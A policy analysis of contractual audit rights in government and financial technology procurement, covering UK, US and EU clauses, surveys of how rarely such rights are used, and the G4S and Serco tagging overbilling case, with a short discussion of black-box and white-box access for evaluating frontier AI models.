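# What contractual audit rights have delivered in technology procurement, and what they could deliver for frontier AI models

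## What an audit right is and what has to happen for it to work

An audit right is a contract term that lets the customer, or someone the customer appoints, check a supplier's records, controls or systems. Governments, banks and large companies put such terms into contracts for cloud services, outsourced IT and defence software. Some audit rights cover only documents that the supplier sends to the auditor, such as invoices, policies and test reports. Others include an inspection right, which lets the auditor enter the supplier's premises or examine a system directly. Audit rights could in principle also let outsiders examine the most capable AI models, which developers mostly run on machines they control and sell as a service.

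Customers need an audit right because the supplier owns the system. A department that outsources its payroll, or a bank that moves its records to a cloud provider, buys only the use of a system. The supplier keeps the servers, the source code, the staff and the logs that would show whether the service ran as promised. General law gives the customer little access to any of this. A buyer of goods can usually examine them on delivery, but a cloud service isn't delivered in a form the customer could inspect. A court can order a supplier to hand over documents, but usually only once a lawsuit has begun or is close, which is late for a customer who just wants to find out whether anything is wrong. Some public bodies, such as the UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government, have their own powers under statute, but an ordinary customer has to rely on its contract.

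The contract often starts from the supplier's own terms, even when the buyer is the US military. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation*, a Pentagon purchasing memo in force since 1 February 2026, contracting officers must generally buy cloud services on commercial terms, such as licence agreements and terms of service, and must write the provider's terms into the contract. The office that needs the service must separately specify which audits and inspections the provider will have to support.

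### Charges, controls and the system itself

An auditor can check a supplier's charges, its controls or the system itself, and that choice affects what the auditor can conclude. An audit of charges compares what the supplier billed with what it spent or delivered, using financial evidence such as timesheets, purchase invoices and overhead allocations. Many such audits rely on open-book accounting, in which the supplier shows the customer its costs and profit on the contract. In an audit of controls, the auditor reads policies, samples records and interviews staff to check whether the supplier follows the procedures it promised, such as closing a departing employee's account on their last day or testing the backups every quarter. In an audit of the system, the auditor inspects the configuration, reads the code or runs tests, and so does not have to trust the supplier's paperwork.

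A clean result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A supplier can bill accurately for an insecure service. It can also follow every written procedure while running code with a security flaw that no procedure covers. The checks also require different expertise. Any competent accountant can check an invoice, but far fewer people can read a cloud provider's source code and tell whether it is safe.

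### The UK government's Schedule 19

The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023) is a template for complex, high-risk government service contracts worth more than £20 million, including IT outsourcing. Version 2.2, published in February 2025, moved the audit terms from Schedule 19 to Schedule 15. Schedule 19 in that version covers dispute resolution, so anyone comparing older and newer contracts could look in the wrong schedule.

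The UK Government's *Schedule 19 (Financial Reports and Audit Rights)* (2024), as it appears in one contract, gives the audit right to the buying department and its "Audit Agents". These include the department's own auditors, the National Audit Office, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and any party the department formally appoints. The department can therefore appoint an outside specialist, and the schedule gives the supplier no veto over the choice. The department may instead require the supplier's internal audit team to do the work and hand over its report, which is less independent but presumably cheaper. The right lasts for the term of the contract and 18 months afterwards.

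The contract lists twenty purposes for an audit, covering charges, controls and the system. Auditors may verify costs, check compliance with the contract and the law, inspect the IT environment, and review records from the system's design and testing. The supplier's open-book data is detailed enough to show the unit cost of hardware and the profit margin. The supplier must give reasonable access to sites and equipment, and access to its system and staff, and must secure the same cooperation from its subcontractors. If the department suspects fraud or a security breach, it does not have to tell the supplier what it is looking for.

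The department must try to give 15 working days' notice of an audit, but it is not obliged to give that much. It may audit the same supplier at most twice in a contract year, unless a regulator imposes the audit or the department has reasonable grounds to believe that the supplier has broken the contract. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) describes the right more loosely, saying that departments can audit "for any reason". But the schedule's wording is about assessing the supplier's compliance, and a supplier's lawyer would probably hold the department to that.

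The versions differ on confidentiality. The 2024 text bars auditors from the confidential information of the supplier's other clients and from any part of the IT environment that contains it. Neither limit appears in the UK Government's *Schedule 19 (Financial Reports and Audit Rights)* (2022) or in its renumbered successor, *Schedule 15 (Financial Reports and Audit Rights)* (2025). The exclusion restricts the auditor little on a system that serves one department, but it could put most of a shared cloud platform out of reach, because many customers' data sits on the same machines.

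The remedies are the schedule's strongest part, at least where money is concerned. The UK Government can recover any overpayment with daily interest and the cost of the audit, or deduct the amount from what it owes. If it has underpaid, the supplier gets nothing extra. The supplier must correct any other default, and for some defaults it must also go through a formal rectification process. If the audit uncovers a material default, the supplier pays the department's reasonable costs. In other cases, each side bears its own. A supplier can still delay the process by contesting a finding, because the UK Government's guidance says disputes go first to negotiation between executives, then to mediation if either side wants it, and only then to a court or an arbitrator.

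### The US defence cloud clause

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) sets the rules for US military purchasing. Contracting officers put its clause DFARS *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023) into contracts for IT services, including commercial ones, and it applies when the contractor uses cloud computing to do the work. One sentence of the clause requires the contractor to give the government or its authorised representatives access to all government data and "government-related data", to the staff who work on the contract, and to any facility that holds government data. This access is for audits, investigations, inspections and similar activities, "as authorized by law or regulation". That phrase leaves it somewhat unclear whether the clause itself creates a right to audit or only provides access for audits that another rule already allows.

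This clause gives auditors generous physical access, but its definition of "government-related data" limits what they can examine. The term covers what the contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating the government's data. It excludes the contractor's business records and any procedures, code or algorithms that are not "uniquely applied" to government data. A cloud provider runs much the same software for all its customers, so an auditor could enter the data centre, look through the government's files and question the engineers, but still have no right under this sentence of the clause to read the code that runs the data centre. Nor could the auditor demand the accounts, so the clause is not much use for checking a bill.

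Separate paragraphs on cyber incidents require the contractor to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting an incident. The contractor must also give the Pentagon, on request, any further information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis. This access may be broader than the ordinary access right because it covers whatever the investigators need.

This DFARS clause sets no notice period, allocates no audit costs and attaches no remedy to a finding, so the government has only the remedies available elsewhere in the contract or in law. Its confidentiality terms protect the government's data from the contractor but don't limit what auditors may do with what they learn about the contractor. The clause does have a flow-down, which requires the contractor to put the same term into every subcontract that involves or may involve cloud services. Without it,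 access could end at a prime contractor that holds none of the data.

### What DORA requires in financial firms' contracts

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation on technology risk in finance, lists what financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers must contain and leaves the drafting to the parties. The audit terms, in Article 30(3)(e), are compulsory only where the service supports a "critical or important" function. A bank would need them for its payments system but probably not for its meeting-room booking software.

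Where these rules apply, the contract must give "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the firm, a third party it appoints and the firm's supervisor. No other agreement or supplier policy may hinder those rights in practice. Auditors may copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations. EU authorities also oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

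However, where unrestricted access would affect the rights of other clients, the parties can agree on "alternative assurance levels", though Article 30 does not specify what would count. In 2023 someone asked the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, EIOPA, whether a contract that already grants unrestricted access needs this provision. EIOPA's *2751* (2023) lists the question as "rejected", so it got no ruling there. A European Union memorandum on the detailed rules under DORA adds that firms may use third-party certifications where appropriate, so a certificate can sometimes take the place of a visit.

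Several customers of the same supplier may also audit it jointly, in what is called a pooled audit. EIOPA's *DORA 252* (2025) confirms that DORA allows this, provided each firm keeps the right to run its own audit. The smallest firms, which the regulation calls microenterprises, can agree to leave the auditing to an independent third party that the supplier appoints.

The European Union set neither a notice period for audits nor a rule on who pays for them, so the firm and the supplier have to negotiate both. By contrast, the article that covers audits requires the supplier to help with an incident for free or at a price agreed in advance.

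The main remedy under DORA is exit. Contracts must let the firm terminate for a significant breach or for demonstrated weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risk, and must provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. DORA requires nothing like the UK's refund with interest. Termination is a drastic remedy, and a bank that would need years to leave its cloud provider may find it hard to threaten credibly.

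### From clause to consequence

These texts have an effect only if the clause is in the contract and someone uses it. The supplier then has to give access, the auditor has to be able to interpret what the supplier shows, and a finding has to have a consequence. If any of these steps fails, the customer may be little better off than with no audit right.

The texts cover some steps more fully than others. DORA requires firms to decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and what to examine, while the UK schedule and the US clause do not require the customer to audit at all. To help with interpretation, the UK schedule requires the supplier to provide a "Financial Representative", a skilled member of staff who explains the figures, and DORA requires firms to verify that anyone auditing a highly complex service has the skills to do so.

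Because a contract has to pass every step, the share of contracts that yield a result is a product:

$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of contracts that contain the clause. Each later $p$ is the share of contracts that pass its step, out of those that passed every earlier step. The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 contracts.

| Step | Share passing | Contracts left |
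|---|---|---|
| The clause exists | 80% | 800 |
| Someone uses it | 25% | 200 |
| The supplier gives access | 75% | 150 |
| The auditor can interpret what they see | 60% | 90 |
| A finding has a consequence | 50% | 45 |

Four of the five shares are at least half, yet only 4.5% of the contracts yield a result. Putting the clause into every contract would raise the number that yield a result from 45 to about 56. If customers used the right half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the number would rise to 90, provided the other shares stayed the same. They might not, because customers presumably audit first where they already suspect something, so the extra audits would probably find less.

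Real figures can't always be multiplied together. If a survey finds that customers audited 20% of all their contracts, that figure already accounts for the contracts with no audit clause. Multiplying it by the 80% of contracts that have a clause would count the missing clauses twice.

The product $R$ also leaves out some of the value of an audit right, because it measures only how often audit rights visibly lead to action. A customer learns something from a clean audit even though there is no finding to act on. A supplier that expects an audit may also behave better, even if the audit never happens.

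### Frontier models and the two kinds of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a lab is a company that develops such models. An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the lab that tests a model or reviews the lab's safety claims. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, which is roughly what any paying customer can do. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal computations and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

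In procurement terms, white-box access is a right to inspect the system itself, and clauses written for cloud services do not clearly cover it. The DFARS clause excludes code and algorithms that are not unique to government data, and that exclusion would probably apply to the weights of a model that a lab sells to everyone. White-box access also makes the interpretation step harder, because an evaluator cannot tell what a model will do just by reading its weights, whereas an accountant can work out from a full ledger what a customer should have paid.

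## Getting audit rights into the contract

A cloud provider usually writes one set of standard terms for all its customers. If those terms contain no audit right, a customer who wants one has to bargain for it. A provider may make an exception for a large customer, but a small one usually has to accept the terms or go to another provider, whose terms are likely to be similar. Hon, Millard and Walden of Queen Mary University of London interviewed providers, customers and lawyers for *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), and found that mainly large customers, such as banks and governments, got changes to standard terms. Some providers offered an independent certificate in place of an audit by the customer.

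### The EU institutions' Microsoft licence

Even a very large customer can end up with an audit clause that is hard to use. Over 45,000 staff of EU institutions used Microsoft products under a joint licence signed in 2018. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how those institutions handle personal data, examined the licence and concluded that the institutions lacked meaningful audit rights. According to the EDPS's *Outcome of own-initiative investigation into EU institutions' use of Microsoft products* (2020), the licence did contain an audit clause, as EU law requires when a supplier handles personal data for an institution. But the clause only repeated the wording of the law, without saying what Microsoft would do to comply.

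The details were in Microsoft's standard Data Protection Addendum, which provided for security audits at least once a year by outside auditors whom Microsoft chose and paid. It did not say whether these audits covered subcontractors, and they appeared to leave out a number of online services. Customers could ask for more only if Microsoft's existing reports and documents could not reasonably meet their needs. Even then, Microsoft promised only to "promptly respond", and the EDPS observed that the response could be a refusal.

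The EDPS did not accept Microsoft's security audits as a substitute for the institutions' own. A supplier can pass a security audit while using personal data for purposes that the customer never approved. The law also requires the supplier to allow audits that the customer conducts or commissions, so one commissioned by Microsoft could not meet the requirement. The EDPS thought that the institutions could use Microsoft's reports to help decide where to look, but that they still had to be able to check the evidence themselves.

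A better audit clause alone might not have been enough, because Microsoft could change much of the contract. The licence incorporated Microsoft's standard terms by reference, and Microsoft published a new version of one of those documents every month. The licence was ambiguous about which document prevailed in a conflict, and the EDPS saw a high risk that the standard terms would override what the institutions had negotiated. In January 2020 Microsoft moved important data protection terms into the new addendum. The addendum had not existed when the institutions signed, so it became unclear whether those terms still applied to them. The EDPS recommended requiring both sides to agree to any change that affected data protection.

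The European Commission signed a new licence with Microsoft in May 2021, and 68 other EU bodies joined it, according to the procurement notice on TED, the EU's public tenders site. The EDPS (2024) welcomed the licence's "detailed audit provisions", which allow the Commission to scrutinise how Microsoft processes data to provide its online services and software. However, the same decision found that the Commission was still breaking data protection law, for example by not specifying which kinds of personal data Microsoft could collect for which purposes. The EDPS assessed the position five days after the signing, too soon for the audit provisions to have had any effect, but it found that most of the infringements were continuing in March 2024.

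The EDPS ordered the Commission to fix the problems by 9 December 2024 and to suspend some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission and Microsoft amended the licence again, and the EDPS closed the case in July 2025 with a letter, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025). The orders presumably strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, because the Commission could tell Microsoft that it was not free to accept the old terms. Most customers have no regulator pressing them and would have to offer more money or threaten to leave.

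### Subcontractors

An audit clause binds only the companies that signed the contract, so a customer needs a flow-down to reach the supplier's subcontractors.

In 2006, the US Department of Education's auditors asked a subcontractor for the IP addresses and network diagrams of a system it hosted for the department. The subcontractor refused and argued in court that the investigation might compromise the security of its other customers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IGs seek better access to federal clouds* (2014). Chuck Coe, who ran the department's IT audits, says in AFCEA's *Federal IG Access to Data Overcast by Rush to the Cloud* that the contract language "did not flow down properly" to the subcontractor. Coe worked for the department's inspector general, an independent office that audits and investigates the department and can issue subpoenas under a 1978 statute. He used that power, which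 a private customer would not have had, and won after a year.

The EU institutions could hardly tell whether Microsoft had passed its data protection duties on to subcontractors, as the law required. When Microsoft took on a new subcontractor, it told them the company's name, the general type of service and the country where the company was based. An institution that objected could only cancel the affected service, or the whole suite if the service was part of one. The EDPS recommended requiring Microsoft to supply the relevant parts of its subcontracts on request, which would at least let a customer check whether they included those duties.

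### The 2014 review of US cloud contracts

The widest count of these clauses comes from the US agencies' council of inspectors general, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). In 2014, inspectors general at 19 civilian agencies used a common list of questions to review 77 commercial cloud contracts worth about $1.6 billion. CIGIE estimated that agencies had 348 cloud contracts worth about $12 billion, according to Federal News Network (2015), so the review covered about 22% of the contracts and 13% of their value. Each inspector general chose which contracts to review, so the results may not be typical of the rest.

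None of the 77 contracts contained every recommended term, but the list also included such things as detailed service levels and rules for preserving data, so a contract could fall short and still contain an audit right. More than half of the contracts lacked language giving inspectors general "full and unrestricted access" to the facilities, records and staff of the contractor and its subcontractors.

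*Audit of the Department's Cloud Computing Efforts Identified Contractual Deficiencies* (Crawley, 2014) gives the Department of Commerce's results contract by contract. The inspector general's office selected six of 35 contracts, without random sampling.

| Provider | Contract value | Access for the inspector general | Access for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | $2.4 million | No | Yes |
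| GovDelivery | $2.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | $9.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| ServiceNow | $1.4 million | No | No |
| Fiberlink | $7.1 million | No | Yes |
| Google | $4.7 million | No | Yes |

Four of the six contracts lacked a clause giving the inspector general access, although the department's own purchasing rules contained one. But five of the six gave the agency itself access to the provider's facilities and records, so that it could check how well the provider protected government data. So in three of the six contracts, the customer had some right to inspect but its independent auditor did not. This gap is smaller than it first appears, but it matters if the agency would rather not find a problem with its own purchase.

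Contract size does not explain the pattern. The Census Bureau had contracts of almost equal value with Akamai and GovDelivery, but only one contained the clause. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Amazon contract gave the inspector general access, while the Deloitte contract, worth about six times as much, did not. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Audit of the CFPB's Acquisition and Contract Management* (2014) reports that officials said the guidance they had used to draft the contracts never mentioned the clause. CIGIE similarly attributed the wider results to agencies' lack of a single authoritative list of what a cloud contract should contain. At least some of the missing clauses therefore look like oversights by the buyer rather than refusals by the supplier.

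Sometimes an auditor could not get its own agency to ask for access rights. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs shared draft access language with the department's technology office while the department was planning a $36 million cloud email contract, but the final request for proposals left it out. The deal collapsed in 2013, partly because the two offices disagreed about retaining emails and about access to cloud systems, according to Nextgov/FCW.

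Nine of the 19 agencies also lacked an accurate and complete inventory of their cloud systems. An agency cannot add a clause to a contract it has lost track of, and an inspector general cannot sample it. The USPS OIG's *Management of Cloud Computing Contracts and Environment* (2014) found that the Postal Service's technology and purchasing groups did not always agree on which applications were cloud services. CIGIE's estimate of 348 contracts is therefore probably too low, and the missing contracts are unlikely to be better drafted than those the inspectors general read.

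### Federal rules since 2014

Before the review, Coe had led an effort to add a standard clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rules for US government purchasing. The draft guaranteed that inspectors general would get physical access, documents and system data, and required the same terms in every subcontract. Agencies could already negotiate such terms one contract at a time, but Coe told Nextgov/FCW that "if it's in the FAR, a contractor can't argue with it". By mid-2014 the proposal had stalled, and Coe said industry had not been receptive.

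The Pentagon was working on its own rule at the time, and military contracts now have the DFARS cloud clause, which provides access to facilities and flows down to subcontractors. The FAR, the general rulebook, has helped civilian agencies less. It still doesn't define cloud computing, even after the government rewrote much of it in 2025, according to *Cloud Computing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials at 15 of 24 agencies told GAO that outdated FAR rules impeded their cloud purchases. A definition would make it easier to write a clause that applies automatically to every cloud contract, though it would not itself create an audit right.

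Later reviews don't show whether access clauses have become more common, because they measure other things. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) examined agencies' internal guidance. As of July 2024, only six of the 24 agencies had complete guidance on establishing a service level agreement with their cloud providers, ten had partial guidance, and eight had none. Six agencies said their guidance had gaps because they had used agreements supplied by the providers.

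The closest thing to an audit right in that review was a 2019 White House requirement that contracts for an agency's most important systems give the agency "continuous visibility" of them. Of the 18 agencies that kept such systems in the cloud, 11 had complete guidance on this requirement, two had partial guidance and five had none. Agencies told GAO that standard contract language would help them, and CIGIE had concluded much the same ten years earlier. GAO recommended that the council of federal chief information officers collect and share examples, but by September 2025 the council had not acted.

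According to MeriTalk, CIGIE's later review of the subject, *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security*, drew its lessons from 35 oversight reports issued between 2014 and 2024. It therefore isn't a new count of contracts either.

### The providers' case against individual audits

Providers have good reasons to resist a separate audit by every customer. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and each audits it once every three years. The provider would have to host about 3,300 audits a year, or 13 every working day, and many auditors would ask the same questions about the same machines. The EDPS accepted that a very large provider would want to avoid an unmanageable number of audits.

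But this calculation assumes that every customer with an audit right uses it. A contract can also limit how often the customer may audit, as the UK schedule does, or make the customer pay for the provider's time. Customers can share the work through pooled audits, and the EDPS thought one audit should be able to satisfy several of them. The cost is therefore a good reason to restrict how customers audit, but a weak reason to deny them the right altogether.

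The risk to other customers is a stronger objection. A provider has legal duties to everyone whose data it holds, and an official who enters a shared data centre could see information about people who have nothing to do with the government. Trey Hodgkins of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that nobody seemed to have anticipated this legal boundary "until someone actually bumped into it". The worry is probably greater with an inspector general, who can open a criminal investigation, than with a bank checking its supplier.

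One answer is to keep the government's data separate. After losing in court, the subcontractor in the Education Department case moved the department's data out of its shared cloud. Pentagon guidelines from March 2014 likewise required cloud providers to separate the government's data and to let officials examine it without the provider's staff present if the officials asked. Separation raises costs, because much of the saving from cloud computing comes from sharing machines. It also does little to help an auditor who needs to examine the shared parts of the system, such as the software that keeps customers' data apart. An auditor could examine some of those parts under a confidentiality agreement, using test data, but the provider would still reveal details that might help an attacker.

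Large providers have nonetheless accepted audit clauses when a government customer insisted. Microsoft agreed to detailed audit provisions for the EU institutions, and Amazon's contract with the CFPB gave the inspector general access to its facilities, records and staff. Signing such a clause is a fairly small burden if the provider expects few customers to use it, so these contracts are better evidence that providers will grant audit rights than that they would accept frequent audits.

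## How often audit rights are used

The best available count of how often customers use an audit right comes from a survey of UK government contracts, which covered open-book accounting rather than inspections. For *Open-book accounting and supply-chain assurance* (2015), the National Audit Office asked central government bodies about 334 contracts, each with spending of at least £1 million in the financial year 2013–14. It asked whether the contract entitled the government to a more detailed breakdown of the supplier's costs than an invoice gives, whether the government had received that breakdown for the year, and whether anyone had checked it.

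The auditors weighted the answers to represent all such contracts and estimated that 31% had an open-book clause. In 23% of all contracts, the government had a clause and received the data. In 19%, it also took some step to verify the data.

### Where the UK contracts dropped out

The government received data under about 74% of the contracts that had a clause (23 ÷ 31), and it verified the data in about 83% of those cases (19 ÷ 23). Out of every 100 contracts, 69 had no clause, 8 had a clause but yielded no data, and 4 yielded data that the government did not verify.

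By far the most common reason contracts dropped out was that they had no audit clause. The estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the 31% of contracts with a clause runs from 19% to 46%. But even at 46%, 54 contracts in 100 would have had no clause, which is more than could have dropped out at all the later steps combined.

If departments had collected and verified data under every clause they already had, the final share would have risen from 19% to 31%. If every contract had contained a clause and departments had used the new clauses as often as the old ones, it would have risen to about 61%. The second figure is surely too high, because departments tend to put clauses where they expect to need them. Some bodies said they had left the clause out because the contract had a fixed price or suppliers had competed for it. Others said the supplier had refused, or the standard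 agreement they bought under didn't include one. The National Audit Office concluded from these answers that many more contracts should have the clause, though it did not want full open-book accounting in every contract.

The results look better when measured by spending, because larger contracts were more likely to have a clause. Of contracts worth between £1 million and £10 million a year, 25% had one, against 65% of those worth between £10 million and £50 million. The Ministry of Defence also raises the totals. It has used a form of open-book accounting since 1968, and it had a unit of 420 staff to analyse suppliers' costs.

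| | Share of contracts | Share of spending | Share of spending without the Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause exists | 31% | 57% | 42% |
| Government also received data | 23% | 52% | 31% |
| Government also verified data | 19% | 50% | 28% |

The lower two figures in each spending column come from multiplying the share of spending with a clause by the published rates for receiving and verifying data. The last column is more reliable, since the confidence interval for the 57% runs from 19% to 89%. Excluding the Ministry of Defence, the government verified data on a little over a quarter of its spending, and the lack of a clause was still the main reason the rest went unverified.

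Even the 19% probably overstates how often anyone carried out an audit. "Verified" could mean that the contract manager had read the figures at a desk, and the auditors did not check departments' answers. The survey also covered every kind of contract, so rates for outsourced IT or cloud services could be quite different.

### Why an earlier report called the clauses "rarely used"

The National Audit Office's *Transforming government's contract management* (2014), published ten months before the survey, said that open-book clauses "were rarely used". That seems inconsistent with departments receiving data under these clauses in three-quarters of cases. The National Audit Office's statement drew on reviews of 73 contracts. The government ordered those reviews after finding that two outsourcing firms, G4S and Serco, had overbilled it.

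One of these reviews, the UK Government's *Cross Government Review of Major Contracts* (2013), examined 28 large contracts with the two firms. Ten contained open-book clauses, but departments had exercised their rights under only one. On 22 of the 28, departments relied too heavily on the supplier's own performance reports.

The difference between one in ten and three in four probably has several causes. Outside accountants carried out the 2013 review, whereas the 2015 survey relied on departments' own reports. The survey counted any receipt of cost data as use, even if the supplier sent it routinely. It also covered the year in which the overbilling became public, so some departments may have only just started asking. Ten contracts with two suppliers are too few to give a general rate, but they are a reason to treat the survey's 75% as an upper estimate.

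### Canada's unused clauses

Putting an audit clause in every contract, as the UK figures might suggest doing, would not necessarily lead to audits. Canada had more or less done this. The Office of the Procurement Ombudsman's *Procurement Practices Review 2009-2010* looked at eight federal departments and agencies, all of which put a standard audit clause in their contracts. The clause let the government inspect a supplier's records for six years after the final payment and recover any overpayment. The eight bodies said that their procurement managers had carried out no formal audits between April 2007 and early January 2010, though in a few cases they had used the clause informally to get more documents.

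One important exception was a separate audit programme that the government's central purchasing department ran for cost-reimbursable contracts, where the final price depends on the supplier's costs or hours. The department awarded over 4,000 of these contracts a year, worth about C$5 billion. Outside that programme, its procurement officers rarely used the clause, even for large, complex IT projects.

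The eight bodies defended this by saying that finance staff already checked invoices closely, and that the clause was useful even if nobody invoked it because suppliers knew an audit was possible. The Office of the Procurement Ombudsman compared the clause to an insurance policy and accepted that it might deter overcharging, but only if suppliers believed there was some chance of an audit. After almost three years without one, a supplier with a fixed-price contract had little reason to believe that. Suppliers in the cost-reimbursable programme, however, could expect to be audited.

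### Banks' critical contracts

Banks have more reason to audit than most customers, because their supervisors check how they manage suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, collects their registers of outsourcing contracts every year. In the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), 109 banks reported having 29,022 contracts for critical functions at the end of 2022. The banks classed 3,507 of these contracts (12%) as non-compliant with the EU's outsourcing guidelines. Of the non-compliant contracts, 2,123 had gone without an audit for three years.

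About 60% of the non-compliant critical contracts had gone three years without an audit. The ECB gave no matching figure for the 25,515 contracts that banks classed as compliant, so we know only that at least 7% of all critical contracts in the register had gone that long without one.

The banks assessed their own compliance, and the ECB warned that the true number of non-compliant contracts could be higher. The registers also don't show why a contract failed to comply. If banks classed some contracts as non-compliant because nobody had audited them, that would partly explain the high share of unaudited contracts in that group. In *Rise in outsourcing calls for attention* (2024), the ECB nonetheless took the figures as a clear sign that the banks concerned were paying too little attention to outsourcing risks.

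These numbers also provide little information about cloud providers. Only 10,427 of the critical contracts were with suppliers outside the bank's own group, and those contracts covered payments and administrative work as well as technology. The ECB did not report how many of the 2,123 unaudited contracts were with outside suppliers.

A year later, at the end of 2023, the non-compliant share had fallen by about two percentage points to 9.9%, according to the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025). But the ECB also noted a rise in contracts whose last audit was more than three years old, without giving a figure.

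DORA's audit requirements began to apply in January 2025. The regulation also gave supervisors better information about financial firms' suppliers. In April and May 2025, authorities collected registers of firms' technology contracts and used them to choose 19 critical suppliers for direct EU oversight, according to the Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026), written on behalf of the ECB, reports that some banks were still behind in renegotiating their supplier contracts more than a year after the rules took effect. The ECB planned to check their progress through on-site inspections.

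### Why customers leave the right unused

Leaving an audit right unused is sometimes sensible. An audit takes both sides time, and a customer that buys a standard product at a fixed price in a competitive market may learn little from the supplier's accounts. UK policy now allows for this. The UK Government's *Open Book Contract Management* guidance sorts contracts into tiers with different levels of scrutiny, and tells departments to check that the benefits of a tier justify its costs.

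Customers who would benefit from an audit most often cite a lack of skills and staff as the obstacle. In the 2015 survey, 26 of 40 government bodies mentioned this when asked an open question about the limits of open-book accounting. Stradia, a consultancy, studied 20 government contract teams for the Cabinet Office in 2014. Fifteen felt they lacked the resources or competence to use open-book accounting well, and Stradia rated only three as mature users. Even Canada's audit programme for cost-reimbursable contracts had a backlog of compulsory audits, partly because it lacked funding.

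The National Audit Office thought departments overestimated how many accountants they needed. It saw the main skill as a willingness to look at the data and ask questions. Stradia likewise argued that contract managers could examine large items such as staff costs without accountancy training. This argument is more convincing for checking a bill than for examining a technical system.

Often, it was also unclear who was responsible for auditing. Only 23% of the UK bodies had a policy on when to put open-book accounting in a contract. Highways England, which runs the country's main roads, could not answer the survey fully because it kept no central record of where it used open-book accounting. The accountants who reviewed the G4S and Serco contracts found confusion within departments about who was responsible for checking invoices. In Canada, none of the eight bodies had issued specific guidance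 on using the audit clause.

The National Audit Office traced the problem to senior managers, who approved new contracts but then gave them little attention unless something went wrong. Managing contracts had low status even among procurement staff, and departments had no way to measure its value, which made it easy to cut. The Ministry of Justice team managing the electronic tagging contracts, for example, shrank from eight people to five between 2007 and 2012. A department that never expects to audit also has no reason to hire or train auditors, which partly explains the shortage of skills.

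There is less evidence that customers hold back for fear of damaging the relationship. The National Audit Office warned that using open-book data to police prices could make relations adversarial, and reported that suppliers worried about customers using the data opportunistically. But it did not measure how often these worries prevented audits, and 15 of the 40 bodies said open-book accounting could improve the relationship. Suppliers at two workshops were willing to accept demands for information if the customer set them at the start of the contract, which suggests that timing matters. A supplier will probably treat a scheduled audit as routine, but might see a sudden request after years without one as an accusation.

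Dependence on the supplier is a harder problem, because a customer that cannot leave has less bargaining power. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, outsourced its IT under a long contract called Aspire. The National Audit Office found that between 2004 and 2012 HMRC relied too heavily on its suppliers' technical capability, which limited its ability to manage the contract commercially. Under pressure to cut costs, HMRC renegotiated the contract between 2007 and 2009 and gave up several safeguards, including its right to a share of the suppliers' profits above a target. HMRC estimated that the renegotiations saved £750 million, but without a claim on those profits it had less reason to check the suppliers' accounts. From 2012 it regained some of the controls.

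Customers sometimes audit even the suppliers they depend on. The UK government sent auditors into G4S and Serco once it suspected overbilling, even though ending its contracts with them, worth £1.8 billion a year, would have meant paying significant damages and disrupting public services.

Many banks would find it at least as hard to leave their suppliers. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that contracts that are difficult or impossible to move to another supplier made up about 82% of banks' spending on outside suppliers of critical functions at the end of 2023, up from 80% a year earlier. In 95% of these cases, the bank would also find it difficult or impossible to take the work back in-house. Contracts that were impossible to move made up 8.6% of spending, down from 12.5%. The ECB did not compare how often banks audited suppliers that were easy to replace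 and those that were hard to replace, so it remains unclear whether dependence leads banks to audit less or more.

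## Audits of what the customer was charged

The UK's Home Office, and later the Ministry of Justice, which took over the contracts, paid two large suppliers for eight years before anyone in government challenged their bills, even though a supplier's charges should be the easiest thing for an auditor to check. The bills included people the suppliers were no longer monitoring.

### G4S and Serco's tagging contracts

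The outsourcing firms G4S and Serco fitted electronic tags to offenders and people on bail in England and Wales, and checked whether they stayed at home during their curfews. Their contracts began in 2005, and the government had paid them £722 million by March 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (2013). The bill depended on the number of cases, which the ministry knew only from the suppliers' data. The Home Office, which managed the contracts until 2007, had planned to check that data through remote access to the suppliers' databases, but gave up in 2006 because of technical problems with transferring the data securely.

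The National Audit Office does not quote the contracts' audit terms, so it is unclear how much access the ministry could have demanded in those years. A new round of bidding prompted the ministry to look. The contracts were due to expire in April 2013, and the ministry asked the bidders for supporting data. G4S's figures for the average length of a monitoring order looked odd, and G4S could not explain them to the ministry's satisfaction. The ministry then hired the accountants PwC to carry out a forensic audit, which looks for evidence of possible wrongdoing. Around the same time, a former G4S call-centre worker made allegations about the company's operations, and the ministry added them to PwC's remit.

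PwC started work in May 2013 and later extended the audit to Serco. Its staff visited both firms' call centres, watched employees fit tags, tested the billing process and went through individual cases. They found three practices that the ministry disputed:

- The suppliers charged for each court order, even when one person was under several orders and needed monitoring only once.
- They charged from the day after their first attempt to install the equipment, whether or not the attempt succeeded.
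- They kept charging after monitoring had stopped, until a court or prison formally told them to close the order.

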